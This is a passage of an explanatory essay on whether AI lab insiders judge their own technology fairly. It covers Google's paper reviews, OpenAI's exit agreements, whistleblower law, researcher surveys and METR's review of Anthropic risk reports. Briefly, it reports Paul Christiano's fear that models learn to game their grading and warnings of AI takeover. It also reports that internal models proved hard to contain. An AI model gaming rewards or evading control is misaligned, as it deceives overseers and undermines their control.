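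One of the papers covered systems that recommend content, like those on YouTube. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. In the draft, the authors raised concerns that such systems can spread disinformation and increase political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". In a second paper, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. In the third, they showed that AI can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, they removed a discussion of the legal risks, but Google let them publish the finding.

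Google declined to comment on the report. It justified the policy on an internal page by saying that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that the company's scientists had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year.

That December the company also lost Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises a draft. Gebru and her co-authors warned about the energy used in training, training data too large for anyone to check, and fluent text that can easily fool people. They also argued that the money spent on such models drew effort away from systems that might understand language. This was awkward for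 Google employees to write because Google's search engine already used one of these models.

Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper. Dean told staff that it "ignored too much relevant research", such as newer work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had allowed only a day for internal review. Emily Bender, a co-author at the University of Washington, replied that she was open to adding references. The draft already had 128 and mentioned some of the work Dean said was missing. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures, "never for the quality of the literature review". Fortune (2020) reported that Gebru called the process opaque and irregular. She says Google fired her, while Google says she threatened to resign unless it met certain conditions and that it accepted her resignation.

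Dean may have been right that the paper had gaps. To show that the review was fair, Google would need evidence that it also held back papers with similar gaps that praised its models. Le Roux's remark suggests that it did not hold back such papers, though he could speak only for his own. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive-topics process. Gebru, Bender and their colleagues published the paper anyway in 2021, and its name for language models, "stochastic parrots", became famous.

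In February 2021, Google's research executives told staff that they would change the research review procedures before July and were testing a questionnaire to assess the risks of projects, according to a recording of the meeting that Reuters heard (BusinessLIVE, *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals*, 2021).

### What OpenAI's staff could say

OpenAI went further than reviewing papers and restricted what people could say after they left. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he said his equity made up most of his family's wealth.

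When former employees can lose their equity for criticizing a company, their silence is almost no evidence that they think it is safe. Suppose 100 people leave and 40 of them have serious doubts about the company's safety. If half of the doubters would normally speak out, the public hears from 20. If the threat of losing equity reduces that to one in 20, the public hears from only two of the 40.

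Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision allowing it and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such provisions. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

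Two weeks later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of the OpenAI group signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which mostly cover reports of illegal acts, did not help them because many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They accepted that companies may protect trade secrets, but wanted employees to be free to go public if those channels failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline for staff.

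OpenAI still restricted what its researchers could publish. When Miles Brundage left in October 2024, he wrote that it was reasonable for a company to have some restrictions, but that OpenAI's had become too much for him. Fortune (2024) noted that he was not the first person there to have trouble over research they wanted to publish. OpenAI was also disbanding his team and moving its members to other groups. Two months earlier, Kokotajlo had told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 staff who worked on the safety of general AI remained. He connected their departures to the company's growing focus on products. If he was right, commercial priorities were also affecting which questions OpenAI had staff to study.

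WIRED, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, such as the jobs it might replace. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the company, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of the team resigned. Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

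Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits* also reports OpenAI's position that its economists still publish rigorous analysis. Neither reply addresses whether the company held back any particular study. The complaint is harder to assess than the one about Google, where Reuters could compare a draft with the published paper. OpenAI's motive for holding back research would also be less obvious, because a forecast of large job losses may worry politicians but could also persuade investors that the product works.

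### Whistleblower law

The law now covers part of what the open letter asked for. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from using contracts or workplace rules to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety, and from retaliating against those who report one. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

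These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and most engineers. The danger they report must come from a "catastrophic risk", unless they are reporting a breach of the act itself. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Cunningham's complaint about economic research would not qualify, nor would Gebru's about bias and energy use. The act also does not protect employees who go to a newspaper.

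The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff, but a researcher whose employer suppresses a discouraging paper may have no breach to report, because employers can lawfully refuse to publish much research. Developers can also redact parts of some outside reviews of their work.

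### Philanthropic funders

Researchers who want to study AI safety without working for a lab often depend on a few wealthy donors. The largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and distributes money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supports work on AI because it thinks the technology could be catastrophic. A researcher who shares that view is more likely to propose a project it wants to fund than one who thinks the danger is exaggerated. This could let donors shape the field without asking anyone to change a result.

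Some donors have also had ties to the labs. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher. Moskovitz later invested in Anthropic, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major donor to safety research. Their concern about catastrophe might lead them to favour alarming findings, while their investments gave them a reason to hope that Anthropic was handling the danger well.

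*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* warns against treating personal convictions like commercial money. Everyone has convictions, it argues, but industry sponsorship works as a "megaphone" that amplifies one set of interests across a whole field. Writing about tobacco, Bero similarly argues that public health groups also select evidence that suits them, but have less money to spread it. Both arguments depend on how much a funder can spend, so they also apply to a foundation that pays for much of a small field.

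Open Philanthropy has funded some disagreement with its own views on AI. In 2023 it gave $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change them, and one winner argued that AI systems were less than 1 percent likely to become deceptive by default in the way many safety researchers feared. The contest was a small part of its spending, though, and nobody seems to have compared the conclusions of safety researchers who receive its grants with those of researchers who don't.

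Funding for AI safety may soon grow, because much of the equity that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away could go to it. Many outside researchers' grants would then depend on the share price of a company whose models they study.

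## Whether insiders worry less than outsiders

Lab staff who can't publish their doubts can still express them in an anonymous survey or interview. Comparing their answers with outsiders' answers partly tests whether insiders favour their own approach and give warnings too little weight. The comparison can show that the two groups disagree, but not which has judged the evidence better. The result also depends on who counts as an insider. A scientist who trains a model, an executive who sells it and an investor who funds it all have a stake in it, but they know very different things about it.

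### The certainty trough

In his 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie compared how confident people at different distances from the technology were in estimates of missile accuracy. The United States could not fire a missile at the Soviet Union to test its accuracy, so the estimates depended on calculation and on test flights over other routes. The engineers who produced the estimates knew what assumptions had gone into them and were fairly uncertain. Officers and officials who supported missiles and used the estimates but did not produce them were the most confident. The greatest doubts came from people outside the missile programme, such as supporters of the manned bomber, which competed with missiles for money.

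*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) graphs people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from the work on it. Uncertainty is fairly high among those closest to the work, lower among committed users, and highest among outsiders. The certainty trough is the dip among committed users. MacKenzie drew the graph as a sketch of a pattern that several pieces of research suggested. It has no scale, so it can't be used to predict how large the dip will be for another technology.

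The best-known numbers that fit the pattern come from the American space programme. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers at NASA had put the chance of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100 for each flight, while management had put it near 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing at least two was about 39 percent on the engineers' figure and less than one in a million on management's.

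Managers had evidence that their estimate of the risk was too low. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

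NASA officials also treated a warning as reassurance. Challenger was lost after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had eroded some seals of this kind to a third of the depth at which one had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the design had failed in a way nobody understood, and the next flight might be worse.

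The estimates for the shuttle's main engines fit the trough less well. NASA's management again put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, and NASA's own engineers put it at 1 in 300. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, while an independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman made a rough check from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, though only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. One engine would run that long over 500 missions, so the chance of a surprise was at least 1 in 500 per engine on each mission, 20 times Rocketdyne's figure for failure from all causes. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engine best, but they also worked for the company that sold it, and the estimates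 alone don't show which affected their figure more.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen (2005), in *Seductive Simulations?*, found a further difficulty when she interviewed and observed climate modellers. People at several sites build the models and use parts built by others, so it is hard to separate producers of knowledge from users. The modellers were also sometimes less able than some users to identify flaws in their own models. The same difficulty arises in AI labs, where an engineer who trains a model may rely on a safety test that another team designed, and may be too confident in that test for the same reason as a missile officer.

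If the trough applies to AI, a lab's researchers should be less certain of its models than its executives, salespeople and investors, and the strongest doubts should come from people with a rival approach. A survey that groups all of a company's employees together could not detect this pattern.

### What surveys of AI researchers found

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) ran what it believes is the largest survey of AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who began the survey, but the team analysed only 4,260 responses, or 4.3 percent of the people invited. Of these respondents, 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations and the rest in companies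 or the public sector. Most were therefore insiders only in the weaker sense, and few can have worked at a frontier lab.

The results of O'Donovan and colleagues don't really support their conclusion that people close to AI are more uncertain about it, which is what MacKenzie's work would predict. They found a wide range of opinions, but 4,000 people can disagree even if each of them is certain. They also compared researchers with the British public, not with managers or investors. Of the researchers, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, against 57 percent of the public in an earlier official survey. Researchers were also less insistent than the public that AI systems should be able to explain their decisions, so the profession as a whole does seem to worry less than outsiders about opacity.

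People who are more optimistic about AI's benefits are not necessarily less concerned about its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues, who grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by their views of AI's risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, 41 percent, expected both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public.

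The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 11 percent of the 3,718 people who replied named malicious use, 10 percent misuse, 9 percent misinformation and 7 percent jobs. About 3 percent named human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, or making sure AI systems do what people want.

The 3 percent figure is easy to misread because respondents could name only one worry. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe but regards a flood of AI scams as certain might answer "scams". Asking for probabilities gives a very different impression. The research group AI Impacts did this with 2,778 researchers in 2023, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40 percent of them saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes. O'Donovan and colleagues object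 that such questions treat researchers as if they could predict the future. The objection is reasonable, but a single-answer question can't show how seriously people take their second or third worry.

The comparison of universities with industry comes closest to testing the charge against insiders. Karanam, who coded the answers for the UCL team, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same share of researchers in each sector were most worried about extinction. With fewer than 900 answers from outside universities, the survey could have missed a difference of one percentage point, a third of the overall share, but it rules out a large one. Researchers in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which fits the charge. However, they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 percent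 against 4 percent), which doesn't fit, since labs gain from hype.

People's expectations about AI made more difference to what worried them than their employer did. About half of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is inevitable. The survey did not define the term, but it usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Among those who considered AGI inevitable, 5 percent were most worried about extinction or alignment and 2 percent about hype. Among those who did not, the figures were 1 percent and 10 percent. The first group was also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Dismissing a warning about the limits of AI methods can therefore make a person more worried about safety, more eager for fast development, or both.

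Where experts work seems to matter more when the question is about their employers. Pew Research Center's 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which covered 1,013 experts, found that those at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly. People in industry may know more about their companies' precautions, or they may simply be loyal.

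### Doubts about the methods themselves

The strongest warning about capabilities in these surveys came from members of the profession. AAAI (2025), whose 1984 conference had discussed a coming AI winter, surveyed 475 people for a report published that March. About 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. Of those who answered the question about AGI, 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

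Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that 76 percent of all 475 respondents gave this answer, but respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other AI systems with bodies. If half of the 475 answered the questions on AGI, the 76 percent would be about 180 people rather than 361. AAAI's report gives no response rate for the survey and does not break this answer down by employer.

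Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that everyone who works in AI believes in its current methods. Some of the doubters may have had a professional stake in the question, though. Some AAAI members have spent their careers on symbolic methods, and 62 percent of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. The survey also came before the AI-written proofs of 2026, which might have changed some answers.

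Many of the same people opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70 percent were against such a pause. Financial interest could explain their opposition, but so could their doubts, because people who don't expect current methods to produce AGI have less reason to stop work on them.

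Field's own survey looked for the beliefs behind such disagreements. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 took part, a response rate of about 10 percent. They rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI as AI that does better research in science and engineering than the best human scientists. The average ratings for four of the statements were:

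| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but they had no more faith in existing methods. Judging from the published averages, the industry group had only about 14 members, so differences of 0.3 points or less could easily be chance. Safety researchers differed much more from everyone else. They had the most faith in existing methods and were also the most afraid of what those methods would produce. Field recruited most of the safety researchers, apparently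 seven or eight people, through a fellowship programme that also funded his survey.

Field suggests that much scepticism about AI danger comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. For example, 63 percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. (Field slightly overstates the problem in his abstract, where the 21 percent he describes as having heard of the term are those who knew it well or fairly well.) Answers also differed by familiarity with "scalable oversight", the term for methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

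Doubt about the risks could also be the reason some researchers don't know the terms, since a researcher who finds the danger implausible is unlikely to read much about it. Safety researchers know the terms because of their jobs, and they may make up a quarter or more of the roughly 25 people who knew "scalable oversight". The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion.

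Field also ran a small experiment. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI, then asked for their opinions again. Their opinions barely changed, and the differences between texts were too small to distinguish from chance. The result gives little support to the idea that the sceptics only needed to hear the arguments, though a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for knowing the literature.

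### What lab staff have said

None of these surveys separates out the people with the largest stake. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the best published comparison of lab staff and academics. It reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews were about whether AI will take over AI research and set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI designs a better one, faster than the last.

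The lab researchers mostly saw a clear path from current systems to automated research, while the academics more often saw major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experienced scientists can't recognise such ideas in advance. The two groups' views overlapped, though. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one lab researcher expected gradual change rather than the sudden breakthrough people imagine.

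Academics were also more sceptical about the danger. Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and most of those who expressed little concern were academics. But one lab researcher argued against a safety proposal to set fixed "red lines", levels of ability that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. The researcher said that AI might reach such a level without much happening, and that a limit set now would look "pretty silly" later.

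The interviews probably overstate how worried researchers are. Ten of the 25 participants joined through other participants' recommendations or through contacts from a programme that trains people in AI safety. Field and colleagues also used Claude, a model made by one of the labs whose staff they were studying, to sort the transcripts into the categories used in their charts. The interviews included seven lab researchers, so the results would change noticeably if two of them changed their minds.

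AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, is running a larger, anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and plans to publish a report. The questions cover what concerns people know of, what stops them from speaking up, and how their companies evaluate concerns. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer, and AIWI has included trivia about the industry to catch impostors. The answers could show how often fear keeps staff silent, but they will be weaker evidence on whether staff worry more than outsiders do, because AIWI is surveying only employees, and those with a concern have the most reason to respond. Labs have also used surveys of their own staff as evidence in risk reports, but employees may be less frank when answering their employer.

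An earlier survey had a far better response rate because it went to a small group of specialists. GovAI's *New Survey* reports that 51 of the 92 experts contacted, who came from labs, universities and civil society, replied. They broadly agreed on many safety practices that labs should follow. But the organisers had chosen leading experts on safety and governance, so the experts' agreement is weak evidence of what an ordinary engineer thinks.

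On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. "Many" might be a small share of companies with thousands of employees, and reporters hear mostly from people who want to talk. But neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

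The same month, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* (2026). Christiano, who worked at OpenAI until 2021, is known for helping to pioneer training AI on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training strengthens whatever earns good ratings. He fears that this general kind of training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

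### Access, culture, selection and publicity

Lab staff seem more willing than academics to dismiss warnings that current methods will stall, but many of them issue safety warnings themselves. The evidence that they dismiss capability warnings comes mainly from a handful of interviews, and the evidence that they fear for safety comes largely from press reports and statements by individuals. The idea that insiders worry less than outsiders therefore looks doubtful on safety for researchers at frontier labs. It looks more plausible on capability, though events so far have mostly supported the labs' view that current methods will keep improving.

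One explanation is that lab staff have seen more. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside had watched progress firsthand and had repeatedly heard false arguments that it would stop. Outsiders work with older models. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia who helped write the AAAI report, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems because perception lags a year or two behind the technology. Most of the people Field and colleagues interviewed expected labs to share less and less of their most advanced research systems, which would widen the gap between what insiders and outsiders have seen. An employee who has watched a model do something is right to dismiss a critic's warning that it is impossible.

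Access gives insiders less reason for confidence about models that nobody has built yet. It also doesn't seem to produce agreement by itself, since the four former lab researchers had mixed views about how clear the path was. They may have left because they already had doubts, or changed their minds once they were away from their colleagues.

Lab researchers and academics also differ in how freely they discuss self-improving AI. Lab researchers said that their leaders raised the subject and encouraged them to discuss it. A doctoral student said that an academic who brought it up risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. The AAAI report traces this caution to several rounds of broken promises, after which AI researchers "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future". Academics are therefore not a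 neutral standard for measuring the bias of lab staff. Their caution would have served them well in 1984, but it may have made them too slow to accept the evidence of the past two years.

Selection could produce the same pattern without anyone changing their mind. Some of the lab researchers mentioned that "deep believers" in AI often leave academia for the labs. If these believers already thought powerful AI was close and dangerous, they would bring both opinions with them. The UCL results make this plausible, since researchers in general who believed in AGI also tended to worry about extinction. The safety researchers in Field's survey also combined faith in existing methods with fear of them. Probably few of them worked at a frontier lab, so access to secret models can't explain their views.

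Sceptics in the interviews preferred a fourth explanation, that labs exaggerate what their systems can do because they answer to investors rather than reviewers. This may well affect what executives say in public. It is less convincing for researchers who spoke anonymously, because they could not attract customers or credit by exaggerating. It also fits badly with the staff concerns that Axios reported five days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, since a company earns nothing from a model it cannot release. Some of those employees may have had other aims, such as winning an internal argument or bringing about regulation.

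Publicity probably affects executives more than researchers, and if MacKenzie's certainty trough applies here, executives would also be more confident than researchers. At NASA, the risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 came from the people with the authority to launch. Nobody seems to have asked an AI lab's researchers and the executives who approve its releases for separate estimates of the same risk.

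## What outside review found in lab self-assessments

Surveys of what lab staff believe can't show whether a lab judges its own models fairly. To find out, outsiders have to examine the evidence behind the lab's judgment and draw their own conclusions. METR, the nonprofit that Tom Cunningham joined after leaving OpenAI, has done this several times since 2025, mostly with assessments by Anthropic. METR has an interest of its own, because its work would matter less if AI turned out to be harmless, but it has much less at stake in Anthropic's success than Anthropic's employees do.

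### Risk reports and capability thresholds

A risk report is a developer's published argument about how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote a pilot version in 2025 and said it chose the name "risk report" to avoid suggesting that it had proved the risk was below some predetermined level.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first report under the company's current safety policy. It covers the abilities of all Anthropic's models, including those that only its staff use, and the safeguards around them. It has a section on each of four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Each section gives a rating, such as "very low" or "low". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the next edition, points out that these words have no strict definition, so two people can agree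 about the evidence and still choose different ratings.

The section on automated research concerns the danger that AI will take over the work of AI researchers. Anthropic's policy sets a capability threshold for this, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work, and if it is plausible that the cause is AI doing research rather than more computing power or other inputs.

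Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning. It fears an intelligence explosion that, within a year, has the same effect as multiplying its computing power by between a thousand and ten billion. By the time it reaches the threshold, it plans to have much stronger security, complete logs of its AI development work, and more systematic tests of how its models behave. A company that is behind on these plans has an incentive to conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold yet.

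### The survey of 16 employees

In February Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" because it believed that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to do all of its researchers' work. Its tests no longer supported this very well. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one set of research tests. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on another set, based partly on scaled-down versions of its own projects, would rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

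A score above that line means only that the test can no longer rule out that the model equals an entry-level researcher. Anthropic published the score and conceded that ruling this out was harder than it had been for earlier models. But Anthropic would have taken a score of 0.59 as reassurance, so it should have treated 0.613 as at least mildly worrying.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether Opus 4.6, with better supporting software, could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. They said the model could not manage a vague task for a week by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

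METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined how Anthropic had obtained this result. The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 40 percent. Unanimous answers of this kind therefore can't distinguish a very low risk from a substantial one.

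Respondents could also see from the form what their answers were for. Its title named the stricter safety level being considered, and its first line described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The most important question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording could lead people to understate what the model could do, though it did not object to mentioning the survey's purpose.

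Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure, but noted that people may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form.

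Following up with only some respondents can bias a result even if nobody feels pressure. Suppose 30 of 100 employees think a model could do the job and 70 do not, and one in ten of each group ticks the wrong box. Then 34 people will appear to think it could, 27 from the first group and seven from the second. If the company checks only those 34 answers, the seven will correct theirs and the count will fall to 27. Nobody will find the three people who made the opposite mistake. Checking everyone would have produced the correct figure of 30.

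One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. In the summary of its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR also wrote a second version of the review that assumed Anthropic would correct the passage.

METR objected more broadly that Anthropic had asked about the wrong event. AI could speed up research enormously without replacing every researcher, for example if it wrote all the code and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

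METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. Anthropic had also privately shown METR some supporting evidence, such as examples of the model's mistakes. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating from the published evidence alone. So Anthropic reached a conclusion that METR thought correct, but its method might have produced the same conclusion for a more dangerous model. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer such as "<1% chance".

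### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Over the next few months, research at Anthropic sped up without full automation, as METR had warned it could. In June, the company said that AI had begun to accelerate AI development and that the world should keep open the option of slowing or pausing it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Its second risk report came out in August and covered events up to 15 July. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

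For the August report, Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, in which a model tries to find the causes of past technical problems inside the company. An unreleased model, Model 2, solved 62.8 percent. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. It concluded that the threshold had not been reached, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

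In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR also suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

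The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower. But the difference is only 1.5 percent, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. Readers of the public report needed to know about that uncertainty, yet they learned only that the estimate was below 2, not how close it was.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

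On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

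The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also saw evidence it considered more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders can't check how much it adds.

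Even with all the evidence, it would be hard to say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8, short of a doubling. Under the policy, though, AI only has to be a plausible cause, and Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the results as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a stretch before late 2025, and comparing against that stretch makes the later increase look larger than it would against the fastest earlier period, which is the baseline the policy uses.

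Cotra reports that in the same week, Anthropic had written in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later in November, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on observations of current ones. The policy counts expected acceleration, so Anthropic could say this without conceding that the August report had been wrong about July's models. METR's findings may have influenced the change, but Anthropic also had reason to be cautious because investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing.

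### Why twelvefold speed-ups can fit twofold progress

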